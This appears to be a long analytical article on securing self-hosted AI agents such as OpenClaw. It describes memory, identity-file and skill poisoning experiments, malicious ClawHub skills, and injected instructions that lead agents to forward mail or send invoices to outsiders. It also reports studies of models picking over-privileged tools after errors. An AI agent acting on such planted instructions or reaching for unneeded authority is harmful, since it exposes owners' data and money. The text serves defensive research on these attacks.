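NanoClaw, an alternative to OpenClaw, runs its agents in containers. A container is an isolated environment in which a program can access only the files and network connections made available to it. In VentureBeat, the day after the 2.0 release, Franzen judged that NanoClaw has a smaller attack surface than OpenClaw and makes isolation more fundamental to its design. OpenClaw can also run commands in a container, but its owner has to turn that on.

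For the plumber errand, an owner could give a containerized agent the tax folder and nothing else from the disk. A command searching for browser passwords or the keys to other services would find none. But the agent still has to read and send mail, and a container, like a spare computer, doesn't limit how a mailbox password stored inside it can be used. Franzen compares the two designs, and neither experiment described below included NanoClaw.

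### The case for running one's own agent

OpenClaw's developers argue for their program in terms of ownership, writing in their 2.0 announcement that they are not asking users to trust "one company, one model, or one AI provider". As a security argument, this depends on three premises: the credentials stay with the user, anyone can inspect the code, and the user sets the rules.

OpenClaw keeps the credentials on the owner's machine, and the Drift theft shows why someone might want that. But a remote model still receives the text of the mail, along with the agent's memory files, which OpenClaw loads in every session. An owner who runs OpenClaw with Claude therefore sends Anthropic much the same text as a user of Claude's Gmail connector does, and withholds only the token. Version 2.0 supports models that run on the owner's computer, which would avoid this, but the chat service would still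 carry the requests and answers.

A credential kept at home is also only as secure as the home computer. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June 2026 on skills that included two infostealers for macOS, programs that search a computer for passwords and similar data. An OpenClaw folder that holds tokens for several services is a valuable target for such programs.

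**Inspection.** Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, but Fort observed in February 2026, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, that millions of people were running the program and very few were auditing it. Fort's company sells security research and was advertising its own, but the pace of development supports the observation. The project shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before version 2.0, and that version alone combined over 16,000 proposed changes, more than any owner could have read.

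Experts can inspect the code on everyone's behalf, as the security firm Trail of Bits did in 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. In some cases, a long-running task could keep access that the owner had already revoked. The developers fixed the problems that needed action, but each owner still has to install the update. A vendor can hire auditors too, but anyone can inspect open code and check the fixes without a vendor's permission.

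Inspecting OpenClaw also doesn't cover the skills that people add to it. Owners can download these from ClawHub, a public registry where strangers can publish. According to Auth0, researchers found 341 malicious skills there early in 2026, and by February the count was over 800, roughly a fifth of the registry. The campaign behind them, ClawHavoc, targeted the file where OpenClaw then kept its keys. Even an owner who has chosen a trustworthy program can therefore give its credentials to an unknown author by installing one skill.

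The owner of an OpenClaw agent has more control than any user of a connector. The owner can supply a read-only token, require approval for commands, turn on the sandbox, or refuse an update that changes a default. In Claude and ChatGPT, the vendor decides which of these choices exist. Someone who knows how to secure a server can probably make OpenClaw safer than a connector, for instance by giving the agent a narrow token and running it in a container that holds no other credentials.

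Most owners are not in that position. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that the more access people give such agents, the more interesting and the more dangerous they become, so limiting access for safety also removes some of the reason to install one. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned in January 2026 that the program was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't understand a command line. Owners can also be surprised by what they have permitted. One student's agent created a dating profile for him without his explicit direction.

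The premise about rules therefore holds only for the minority of users with the skill and patience to set their own. Everyone else relies on the project's default rules, which are more permissive than the vendors'.

### How a compromise lasts

An agent that forgot everything after each task would at least start the next one clean. OpenClaw is designed to learn. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, sort the files that it keeps between sessions into three groups:

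- Knowledge: `MEMORY.md`, which holds facts the agent has learned and the owner's preferences.
- Identity: `SOUL.md`, `IDENTITY.md`, `USER.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which describe the agent's character, its owner and its rules.
- Capability: the `skills/` folder, with instructions and scripts.

OpenClaw loads these files into the model's context at the start of each session, and the agent can rewrite them as it works. If a manipulated agent writes a false statement into one of them, OpenClaw will load that statement in every later session, and the agent will treat it as existing knowledge.

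Suppose an outsider gets the agent to record a false address for the owner's accountant. The false address does no harm until April, when the owner asks the agent to send the accountant the year's invoices and the agent sends them to the outsider. The owner's request is genuine, and the outsider's original message may no longer exist. Changing the mailbox password in the meantime would not have helped, because the false address is in the memory file and the agent would be given the new password.

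Malicious scripts in a skill are harder to catch than false memories. The model reads a skill's instructions and can refuse them, but it usually runs the scripts without reading them. A script can do what the owner wants while also doing something hidden from both the owner and the model.

### An experiment with live accounts

Wang, Tu and colleagues tested these attacks in April 2026 on an OpenClaw agent running on a Mac Mini. They gave the agent access to a real Gmail account, the computer's files and the payment service Stripe, which they kept in test mode so that no money moved. The agent's emails went only to addresses the researchers controlled.

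The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, six about leaks of private data and six about actions that are hard to undo. In one, the agent forwards confidential work email to an outside address. In others, it emails a passport scan, refunds recent customers, or permanently deletes messages. For each scenario, they tried the harmful request on a clean agent and then on agents whose memory, identity files or skills they had poisoned. The poisoning and the harmful request took place in separate sessions, except for one type of attack that worked within a single conversation. They ran 88 cases for each of four models and averaged the results over five runs.

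An attack succeeded if the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation. A refusal, a question or any other delay counted as a defense. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Model | No poisoning | Identity files | Skills | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 33.1 | 55.4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 83.3 |
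| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| Average | 24.6 | 64.3 | 68.3 | 74.4 |

Opus 4.6 resisted attacks far better than Sonnet 4.5, but poisoning still more than tripled the success rate of attacks against it. Attacks on Opus 4.6 through skills succeeded in 3.3% of cases when the harmful instruction was in the skill's text, but every time when it was in a script. A model can therefore be very good at refusing harmful instructions it reads and still offer no protection against code it doesn't read.

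The averages measure what happens once an attacker has reached the agent or persuaded the owner to install something, not how often an ordinary owner would suffer such an attack. The researchers sent their prompts to the agent over Telegram and counted every malicious skill as successfully installed. An attacker with only the owner's email address would first have to reach the agent or get a skill installed. The researchers also wrote the attacks by hand, with experience of attacking OpenClaw. But they poisoned only one kind of file at a time, and an attacker who poisoned several kinds at once might do better.

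The researchers then tried three defenses on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest success rates under attack. Adding safety facts to the memory file, such as a note that refunds are irreversible, reduced the success rate of memory attacks from 89.2% to 35.8%. Adding rules such as "confirm before acting on external systems" to the identity files helped less. The best defense was a security skill with a checklist that the agent goes through before each action. It reduced the success rate to 17.5% for memory attacks and 9.2% for identity attacks, but attacks through skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time because scripts run without the checklist. The security skill had little effect unless the agent loaded it at the start of the session.

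A fourth measure told the agent to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. On average across the four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. But the share of legitimate changes that got through, such as a note of a contact's details, also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that protecting the files in effect stops the agent from learning.

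That conclusion may be too pessimistic. An agent that waits for approval hasn't necessarily refused the change, and its owner could still approve the legitimate ones. But the experiment does show that the models couldn't tell good changes from bad ones on their own, so the owner would have to. An owner who gets such requests several times a day may stop reading them.

All four models now have successors, and OpenClaw has changed since the test, so the exact rates are out of date. The result for scripts should stay accurate longer than the others because it depends on what the harness lets run, not on the model's judgment. For this reason, Wang, Tu and colleagues recommend defenses outside the model, such as signed code and sandboxes.

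The study didn't run the same attacks against a vendor's connector, and nobody else appears to have published a matched comparison. The scopes allow a partial comparison. With a `gmail.modify` token and no command line, an agent could not have permanently deleted the mail or wiped its own folder, but it could still have forwarded the confidential work email. A harness that shows each message to the user before sending it would have scored well on that scenario, because the study counts a request for confirmation as a defense. OpenClaw's owner can also turn on approvals, so part of any difference between the designs would come from their default settings.

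### OpenClaw in other companies' packaging

Several companies sell or host their own versions of OpenClaw, so researchers can test whether a vendor's packaging makes the same basic design safer. In April 2026, Wang, Gao and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five derived products on 205 cases in 13 categories, including probing a network, stealing credentials and destroying files.

| Product | Who builds it | Form | Overall attack success |
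|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Cloud service | 16.02% |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw's open-source project | Program on the user's machine | 19.42% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | Cloud service | 29.61% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Cloud service, or a link to a local OpenClaw | 40.78% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | Desktop program | 49.51% |
| QClaw | Tencent | Desktop program controlled through WeChat | 54.85% |

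Four of the five commercial versions did worse than the original. QClaw did worst, although Tencent surrounds it with its own security software and a sandbox. Attempts to obtain credentials succeeded against it 85.71% of the time, and attempts to send data out 80%.

The ranking is an unreliable comparison of the products because they ran on different models. OpenClaw's 19.42% was measured with GPT-5.4 mini, while QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw used GLM-4.6V. A permissive harness can look safe if its model refuses risky requests. The overall rate also includes actions that are often innocent. For example, listing a computer's network connections counted as a successful attack, but an owner might ask for this when troubleshooting a broken connection.

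OpenClaw and KimiClaw allow a fairer comparison because the researchers also tested OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, the model KimiClaw uses. Attempts to move from one computer to others on the network succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% in KimiClaw. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's packaging, which gives the agent more tools and lets it keep working for longer.

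In the paper's own figures, however, OpenClaw did worse than KimiClaw in two categories. Credential theft succeeded 28.57% of the time in OpenClaw and 14.29% in KimiClaw, and sending data out succeeded 20% of the time in OpenClaw and never in KimiClaw. These categories matter more to someone worried about a mailbox than movement across a network does. KimiClaw's web interface blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, which may explain some of the difference. The tests covered only 205 cases across 13 categories, so each gap depends on a small number of cases.

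A company's name on the package is therefore poor evidence that it is safe or unsafe, and what the company added or removed matters more. NVIDIA, for example, built NemoClaw to restrict OpenClaw. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes a policy that limits which files the agent can reach and which internet addresses it can contact, and requires the operator's approval to contact any others. The policy permits services including GitHub and Telegram by default, and an agent with an account on either could use it to send private data out.

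## Least privilege: limiting authority to what a task needs

NVIDIA's policy for OpenClaw lets an agent contact GitHub by default, even when its owner only wants it to reply to a plumber. The usual standard for judging whether such access is excessive is the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the privileges it needs to complete its job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle in 1975, when they wrote about how computer systems protect information.

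Two sets are enough to turn this into a measure. Let A be the operations that a grant of access permits, and T the operations that the task needs. The grant is sufficient if A includes everything in T. The excess authority is what remains of A without T:

```
excess = A − T
```

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) defines A this way and treats it as the reach of any damage the agent could do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarizes the open issues of one GitHub repository, which needs two read-only tools for that repository. An older type of GitHub token with the broad `repo` scope gives the agent around 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. For a user with 50 repositories, that is roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository,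 of which the task needs two.

Both sets change over time. Once the agent has sent the plumber's reply, T is empty, and everything the credential still permits is excess. If someone uses a Gmail connection for five minutes a day, all of its authority is excess for the other 23 hours and 55 minutes.

The permissions a task needs are hard to know in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be quite different. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write in GitLab.

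### The plumber errand, measured

The mail part of the errand needs a search, one opened message and one reply. The table compares these needs with several kinds of Gmail access.

| Access | Enough for the mail part? | Excess authority |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | No, the agent can't reply | Opening every other message |
| Send | No, the agent can't find the invoice | Sending any message to anyone |
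| Read-only and send | Yes | Both of the above |
| Modify | Yes | Both of the above, plus changing existing messages and moving them to the trash |
| Full mailbox | Yes | All of the above, plus permanent deletion |

The first two rows show that a grant can be both too small and too large for a task. If the mailbox holds 20,000 messages, read-only access lets the agent open 19,999 that it doesn't need, and it still can't answer the plumber. A similar count isn't very useful for send access, because the number of possible emails has no practical limit.

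The table applies equally to a connector and to a self-hosted agent, since Gmail enforces a token's scope in the same way for both. What differs is the software around the token:

```
connector:     what the token permits ∩ what the vendor's tools offer
self-hosted:   what the token permits ∪ what the command line can do
```

The symbol ∩ stands for operations in both sets, and ∪ for operations in either set. A vendor's tool list can therefore only reduce the model's authority. A command line adds to that authority, and OpenClaw's default settings do little to limit how much it adds.

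The agent needs to create only one file in the tax folder, but a default OpenClaw agent can also overwrite or delete any file its owner could. A connector with full access to Google Drive can do much the same to the files in Drive. A self-hosted agent with only the read-only and send scopes, running in a container that holds just the tax folder, would have less unneeded authority than either.

### Grants with no clear order

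The grants that would suffice for the plumber's mail are easy to rank, because the read-only and send scopes together permit less than modify access, which permits less than full mailbox access. Xu used Google's and Microsoft's published tables of which permissions authorize which operations to examine how often a task has a single smallest sufficient grant. About 3.2% of the Google tasks had no such grant. In Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, the share was between 29.8% and 33.3%, depending on the type of authorization. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so these rates don't show how often real users would have this problem.

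One of the Google examples is reading information about a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. One sufficient scope allows 286 operations in 10 services, including some that can change BigQuery data. Another is read-only but allows 565 operations in 27 services. Someone who fears unwanted changes should choose the second, and someone who fears disclosure may prefer the first. Subtracting the operations the task needs from those a scope allows gives the excess, but it doesn't show which scope's excess is worse.

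Microsoft rates nearly every permission on a four-level scale, but the ratings don't always help identify the narrower permission. For example, either of two permissions is enough to list and create certain permission grants. Both have the highest rating, though one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which the service accepts requests) and the other reaches 11.

Xu also asked six leading models to choose among sufficient grants. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they chose a grant that no alternative strictly undercut. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option did at least as well on all four of Xu's risk measures: the number of operations, the number of writes, the services reached and the administrative powers. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. A person who sees only the model's choice cannot tell whether a better one existed.

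### Operators and operations

Even the smallest sufficient set of Gmail scopes lets the agent write to strangers. Sharma and colleagues explain this by distinguishing an operator, such as `send`, from an operation, which is the operator together with its operands:

```
send                                    (operator)

send(to = the plumber's address,
     conversation = the invoice,
     text = "I will pay on Friday")     (operation)
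```

An OAuth scope covers operators. The user wants to authorize one operation, and the closest available scope authorizes every email that anyone could write.

Providers could define narrower scopes, such as one for transfers of up to $500. Sharma and colleagues argue that even these can't limit an agent to what the user asked for. Each operand multiplies the number of scopes, and amounts have to be divided into ranges that rarely match the user's request. Under the $500 scope, an agent asked to pay $100 could pay $499. Some values also aren't known when the user grants access. In the plumber errand, the address for the reply is in a message that the agent hasn't found yet.

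Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth published in 2023 as RFC 9396, let a program include specific values in its request for access. For the reply, the request might contain something like this, with an invented type and invented values:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "email_reply",
      "actions": ["send"],
      "recipient": "office@plumber.example",
      "conversation": "invoice-1042"
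    }
  ]
}
```

If the mail provider supported this type of request and the user agreed, the token would permit only a reply to that address in that conversation. This works for a single step whose values are already known. However, the harness can't fill in the address until the agent has found the invoice, so it needs one grant for reading and a later one for the reply. Two consent screens may be acceptable for an errand like this, but of the 100 tasks in Sharma and colleagues' tests, 44 took at least three tool calls and 26 at least five. In their view, using rich requests for such tasks amounts to asking the user to confirm every step.

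Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) note in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that rich requests help only when the authorization service knows the agent's assignment and every service behind it can enforce the result.

### MiniScope's search for the smallest set

As long as services offer only ordinary scopes, an agent can at least hold as few as possible. MiniScope, a program by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, stands between the agent and the services and starts with no permissions. It works as follows:

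1. MiniScope groups the services' tool calls by the OAuth scopes that permit them. It treats a group that supports more calls than another as broader and more sensitive.
2. For each request from the user, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make.
3. MiniScope computes the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan.
4. The user approves or refuses any permission in that set that the agent doesn't already have.
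5. MiniScope checks each call the agent actually makes, and forwards it with the user's credential only if the granted permissions cover it. The agent never holds the credential.

The third step is an integer linear program, a standard kind of problem in which a solver picks whole numbers to minimize a total. A simple version gives each scope s a cost c(s), and a variable x(s) that is 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 if it doesn't:

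```
minimize     the sum of c(s) · x(s) over all scopes
subject to   for every call in the plan,
             x(s) = 1 for at least one scope that permits it
```

In the plumber errand, the solver picks the scopes with the lowest total weight, so its choice depends on the weight given to each scope. If every scope had a weight of 1, it would choose modify access, which needs one scope instead of two. With weights of 2 for read-only, 1 for send and 4 for modify, it would choose read-only and send, for a total of 3. The calculation is exact, but someone has to set the weights. Xu observes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solver's best answer is the only one.

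MiniScope's evaluation used synthetic requests for ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When language models chose the permissions instead, proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope slowed the agent by at most 7%. Its solver also identified six connectors in real use that had more permission than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the simulated user.

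MiniScope limits which permission scopes an agent has, but not what the agent does within them, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Once the user has approved sending email for the reply to the plumber, the agent already has the permission it needs to follow an injected instruction to email a stranger, so MiniScope allows that email too.

### Progent's rules on arguments

That email can be stopped by a rule about its recipient. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system whose rules cover the arguments of a tool call as well as its name. In simplified notation, a policy for the plumber errand could be:

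```
allow search_mail    when query contains "plumber"
allow open_message   when sender == "office@plumber.example"
allow create_file    when folder == "tax"
allow send_reply     when to == "office@plumber.example"
```

Progent checks every call against the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows. Rules can also forbid calls, and those take priority.

Few users would write such a policy for each task, so a language model writes the first version from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then compares the calls that the old and new policies permit. If the new policy permits nothing that the old one didn't, Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs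 approval. For example, an injected instruction may lead the model to propose a rule that allows emailing a stranger, but the rule can't take effect until it is approved.

The user's request doesn't contain the plumber's address, so whether the agent needs approval to reply depends on the first policy. If that policy allows no replies, adding the address expands it, and someone has to approve the change. If it allows a reply to any address, restricting the reply to the address in the invoice narrows the policy and happens automatically. The second approach is more convenient, but a fake invoice from an outsider could then cause Progent to restrict the reply to the outsider's address. A narrower policy isn't necessarily safer if an attacker influences which operations remain. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't protect against attacks that stay within the privileges the task needs,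 and that an ambiguous request can produce a policy that is too broad.

The Progent paper tests its system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% with Progent, while the agent completed about as many of its assigned tasks. In this test, Progent automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions. Both the agent and the policy writer used GPT-4o, which is several generations old. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, which resists these attacks much better on its own, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

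Rules like these work better for a connector than for a command line. A mail tool has a separate argument for the recipient, so a rule can name the plumber. A tool that runs commands has one argument, which can contain any program, so applying a rule would require predicting what that program does. Browser agents pose a similar problem because it is hard to tell from a click what it will do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the browser's requests to the website because these show the action more clearly. An owner who wants argument rules for OpenClaw should therefore give it a dedicated mail tool and remove the general command line, although this would also make OpenClaw less useful.

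### Enforcement outside the model

MiniScope and Progent both leave the final check to an ordinary program. The simpler alternative is to tell the model to follow least privilege, but then the same model has to read a stranger's email and decide whether that email should change what it does. A successful injection can then override that instruction too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in its security guidance that relying on the agent's judgment without an independent check at the tool is a common mistake.

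Millstone and colleagues tested the difference at Redpanda, a company that builds a system of this kind. They placed a program between agents and simulated versions of two business applications, Jira and ServiceNow. The program checked each call and removed records and fields from responses before the model could read them. For the plumber errand, such a program could return only the plumber's messages, which no Gmail scope can do.

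The main comparison, over 3,621 trials with four models, was between agents that had only instructions and agents that also had the program. With the program, the rate of failures, such as protected data reaching the model or a forbidden change going through, fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but some of the lost completions had broken the rules. The rate of completions that were both useful and safe rose by 21.8 percentage points. In four trials, an agent never received a protected value but worked it out exactly from other information and included it in its final answer. Millstone and colleagues therefore don't claim that removing a field keeps its contents secret.

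In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for withholding credentials altogether, since an agent can't misuse a credential that doesn't exist in its context. This is true if nobody has issued the credential. But if a tool only hides the credential from the model, as 1Password does, the agent can still act in the account.

### How often models choose more than they need

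Within the limits that a service or harness enforces, the model still chooses which tool to use. According to Parkinson and colleagues, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of 544 scenarios.

Each scenario was a simulated task with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had ordinary privileges and three had broader ones. For example, an agent that had to change an employee's manager could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The agent had up to five turns. Its choice counted as over-privileged if it used a broad tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient.

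The ordinary tools also failed the first time the agent called them, with a temporary error unrelated to permissions. A later experiment shows that this greatly affects how to interpret the 30% figure. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and recorded when each agent turned to a broad tool. The table gives percentages of scenarios for the seven models with rates available from both studies.

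| Model | Over-privileged, original study | Over-privileged, repeat | Broad tool on first call, repeat | Broad tool at any point, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 56.6 | 8.1 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 38.4 | 3.3 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 62.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 2.6 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 16.0 |
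| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 7.9 |

Few agents started with a broad tool, and most over-privileged choices came after something went wrong. In the original study, GPT-5.2 used a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, tried one ordinary tool first in 13, and tried two first in 35.

The official over-privilege rate also misses many cases. It doesn't count a switch to a broad tool once the agent has tried each ordinary tool once, although in these scenarios a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 often switched at that point, so its over-privilege rate is only 18.0%, even though it used a broad tool in 87.3% of scenarios.

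A low rate can have causes other than good judgment. Llama-3.1-8B scored far better in the repeat than in the original, partly because after its first error it often called tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks. Stopping and reporting is often the right response when an agent is working in someone's mailbox, though the user would have preferred a second attempt.

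Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to teach least privilege. When Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, harmful behavior fell greatly. But the rate of over-privileged choices, those involving more privilege than the task needed, fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0%.

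The repeat study tried the simpler measure of labeling each tool with its privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. Labels alone reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but mostly delayed the switch to a broad tool. Adding an instruction to prefer low-privilege tools and retry before switching to a broader one helped more. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without any broad tool, up from 18.8%, but it still failed to do so on nearly half. Parkinson and colleagues regard labels as an addition to enforcement, not a substitute.

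Neither study used real accounts. If Gmail returned a temporary error during the plumber errand, an agent with only a mail connector could try again or give up. An OpenClaw agent with a command line and a logged-in browser could instead open Gmail in the browser, where no scope limits its access. The more tools an owner supplies, the more ways the agent has to respond to a small failure by using greater authority.

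### Temporary authority with a price

In the paper that cites the 30% figure, Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", which would give an agent little authority by default and more when a task requires it. The owner sets a small baseline and an upper limit. Authority above the baseline is leased for a limited time and draws on a budget that refills. The model sees how much of the budget each request would use, so it can choose a tool that uses less or return a permission early. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the rules even if the model ignores this information.

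The price per minute is roughly

```
multiplier × total weight of the extra permissions held
```

with a surcharge for repeated requests. In the worked example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The multiplier depends on how many of three properties the session has: untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. It is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The issuing program refuses any request that would add the third.

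Suppose an agent that has read public comments must repair a program in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Holding read and write access uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, so holding both for 20 minutes uses 240 units. In the paper's simulation, an agent reads first, requests write access only when it needs it, and returns both when it finishes. It uses 93 units and holds write access for six minutes.

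Under this scheme, the owner would have to approve an exception for the plumber errand, and for almost any other reply to an email. A mailbox contains private data and text from strangers, so the session has two of the properties as soon as the agent searches it. Sending the reply would add the third, so the issuing program would refuse outright. Letting the read permission expire first wouldn't help, because the properties stay with the session. A less strict rule would allow the errand, but it would also let the agent send private mail to a stranger.

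The proposal has no experimental results yet, and the numbers above are illustrative. It requires every route to a service to pass through the issuing program. A default OpenClaw installation doesn't meet this condition because the agent can read stored tokens and use them directly.

### PAuth, step by step

The systems described so far sit between the agent and the service and limit what the agent can do. PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues propose as a replacement for OAuth scopes, instead has each service check whether a call follows from what the user asked. Suppose a user with a Citi credit card and a Chase bank account writes, "If I owe Citi more than $1,000, pay a quarter of my balance from Chase."

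1. The user signs the text digitally, so that the agent can't change it, and the agent passes it to both banks.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program. This model sees the request and descriptions of the tools but no web pages or emails, so an injected instruction in those can't reach it.
3. Ordinary software extracts from the program only what determines each call that the bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice. For Chase, it amounts to this:

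```
balance = Citi.getBalance(user's card)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from user's account, to Citi, balance / 4)
```

4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", which holds the value, a description of how Citi produced it, and Citi's digital signature.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and compares the result with the amount requested.
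6. The amount and recipient match, so Chase makes the transfer. If the agent had asked for $301, or named another recipient, Chase would have asked the user about that particular transfer.

No OAuth scope could contain the $300 figure in advance, because that figure depends on a balance at another bank. The envelope also prevents a manipulated agent from inventing a larger balance, since the agent can't produce Citi's signature.

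Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 harmless tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 adversarial calls. The adversarial calls changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls, both in AgentDojo's environment and with OpenClaw. When a call is blocked, the service asks the user for approval, so a user who approves everything would still let the calls through.

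### PAuth's assumptions

PAuth got its perfect score on harmless tasks after the researchers rewrote any incomplete requests. With the original wording, it accepted 71 of the 100 requests without asking the user. The other 29 left something open, such as which channels a new colleague should join, or told the agent to follow instructions in a file. An agent can fill in such details before it submits the task, but the user then has to check the new text carefully.

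The plumber errand would probably be among the 29. The user doesn't give the plumber's address, and more than one message may match "plumber's invoice". If the mail service's slice directs the reply to the sender of the first match, an outsider could become the authorized recipient by sending a message with a suitable subject line. PAuth would also ask the user about any wording in the reply that isn't in the request, because it compares exact values and cannot predict what a model will write. It therefore suits payments much better than correspondence.

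Each service's model has to translate the request into the right program. GPT-4.1 did so for all the rewritten tasks, and three other models did so for the subsets they received. Two of the researchers checked the slices by hand. The researchers argue that a mistake would nearly always lead to an unnecessary question for the user, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match a wrong call by chance. This argument is convincing for random mistakes and most attacks, but less so when the agent and the service use similar models and misread a sentence in the same way. The wrong call would then match the wrong rule, and the system wouldn't ask the user.

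**Adoption by services.** Chase can check that an amount is a quarter of the balance only if Citi signs the balance. Both banks would need new software and a language model, though the model cost at most about four cents per task on average in the tests. For websites that don't make these changes, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens and performs the checks. A connector's vendor or the owner of a self-hosted agent could run one. But the service would then accept anything the tokens permit, and the protection would depend on the proxy's security.

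PAuth shows each service more of the user's request than OAuth does, because a service can't check a call against a request it hasn't seen. Under OAuth, a bank receives an instruction to transfer $300, while under PAuth it also receives the user's reason for the transfer and anything else in the same message. The researchers' software sends the text to every connected service, including any that the task doesn't involve. If a user writes "pay my divorce lawyer and tell my sister I've moved out", the bank and the mail provider would each receive the whole sentence. Splitting the request into separate tasks would reveal less to each service, but PAuth could then no longer check a payment that depends on the result of an earlier task.

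## Isolation: what a sandbox confines and what it leaves open

PAuth would require new software at every bank and mail provider that an agent uses. Isolation requires nothing from them, because an owner or vendor can simply run the agent in a sandbox or on a separate computer. What this protects depends on which of three boundaries it strengthens:

- The machine boundary limits which files, programs and devices an agent can reach on the computer where it runs.
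- The network boundary limits which other computers and internet addresses it can contact.
- The account boundary limits what it can do in online services with its credentials.

A sandbox provides the machine boundary and often the network boundary. The account boundary consists of scopes, tool lists and rules on arguments, and someone has to set it at the service or in the program that holds the credential.

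### A mailbox token in a perfect container

Suppose an agent runs in a flawless container, so nothing inside can touch the rest of the computer. Its owner has given it a token with Gmail's broadest scope so it can email a plumber, and an outsider then manipulates it through an email. The agent can't open the owner's tax folder, install a program on the computer or copy the passwords saved in the browser. But the token still lets it read, forward to a stranger or permanently delete any message in the mailbox.

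A strict network boundary doesn't stop an agent from sending data out through the services it is allowed to use. If the container can contact only Gmail and the model's provider, the agent can't upload bank statements to the outsider's website, but it can still email them to the outsider, because Gmail delivers to any address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which a sandbox worked as designed and files still left through an approved destination.

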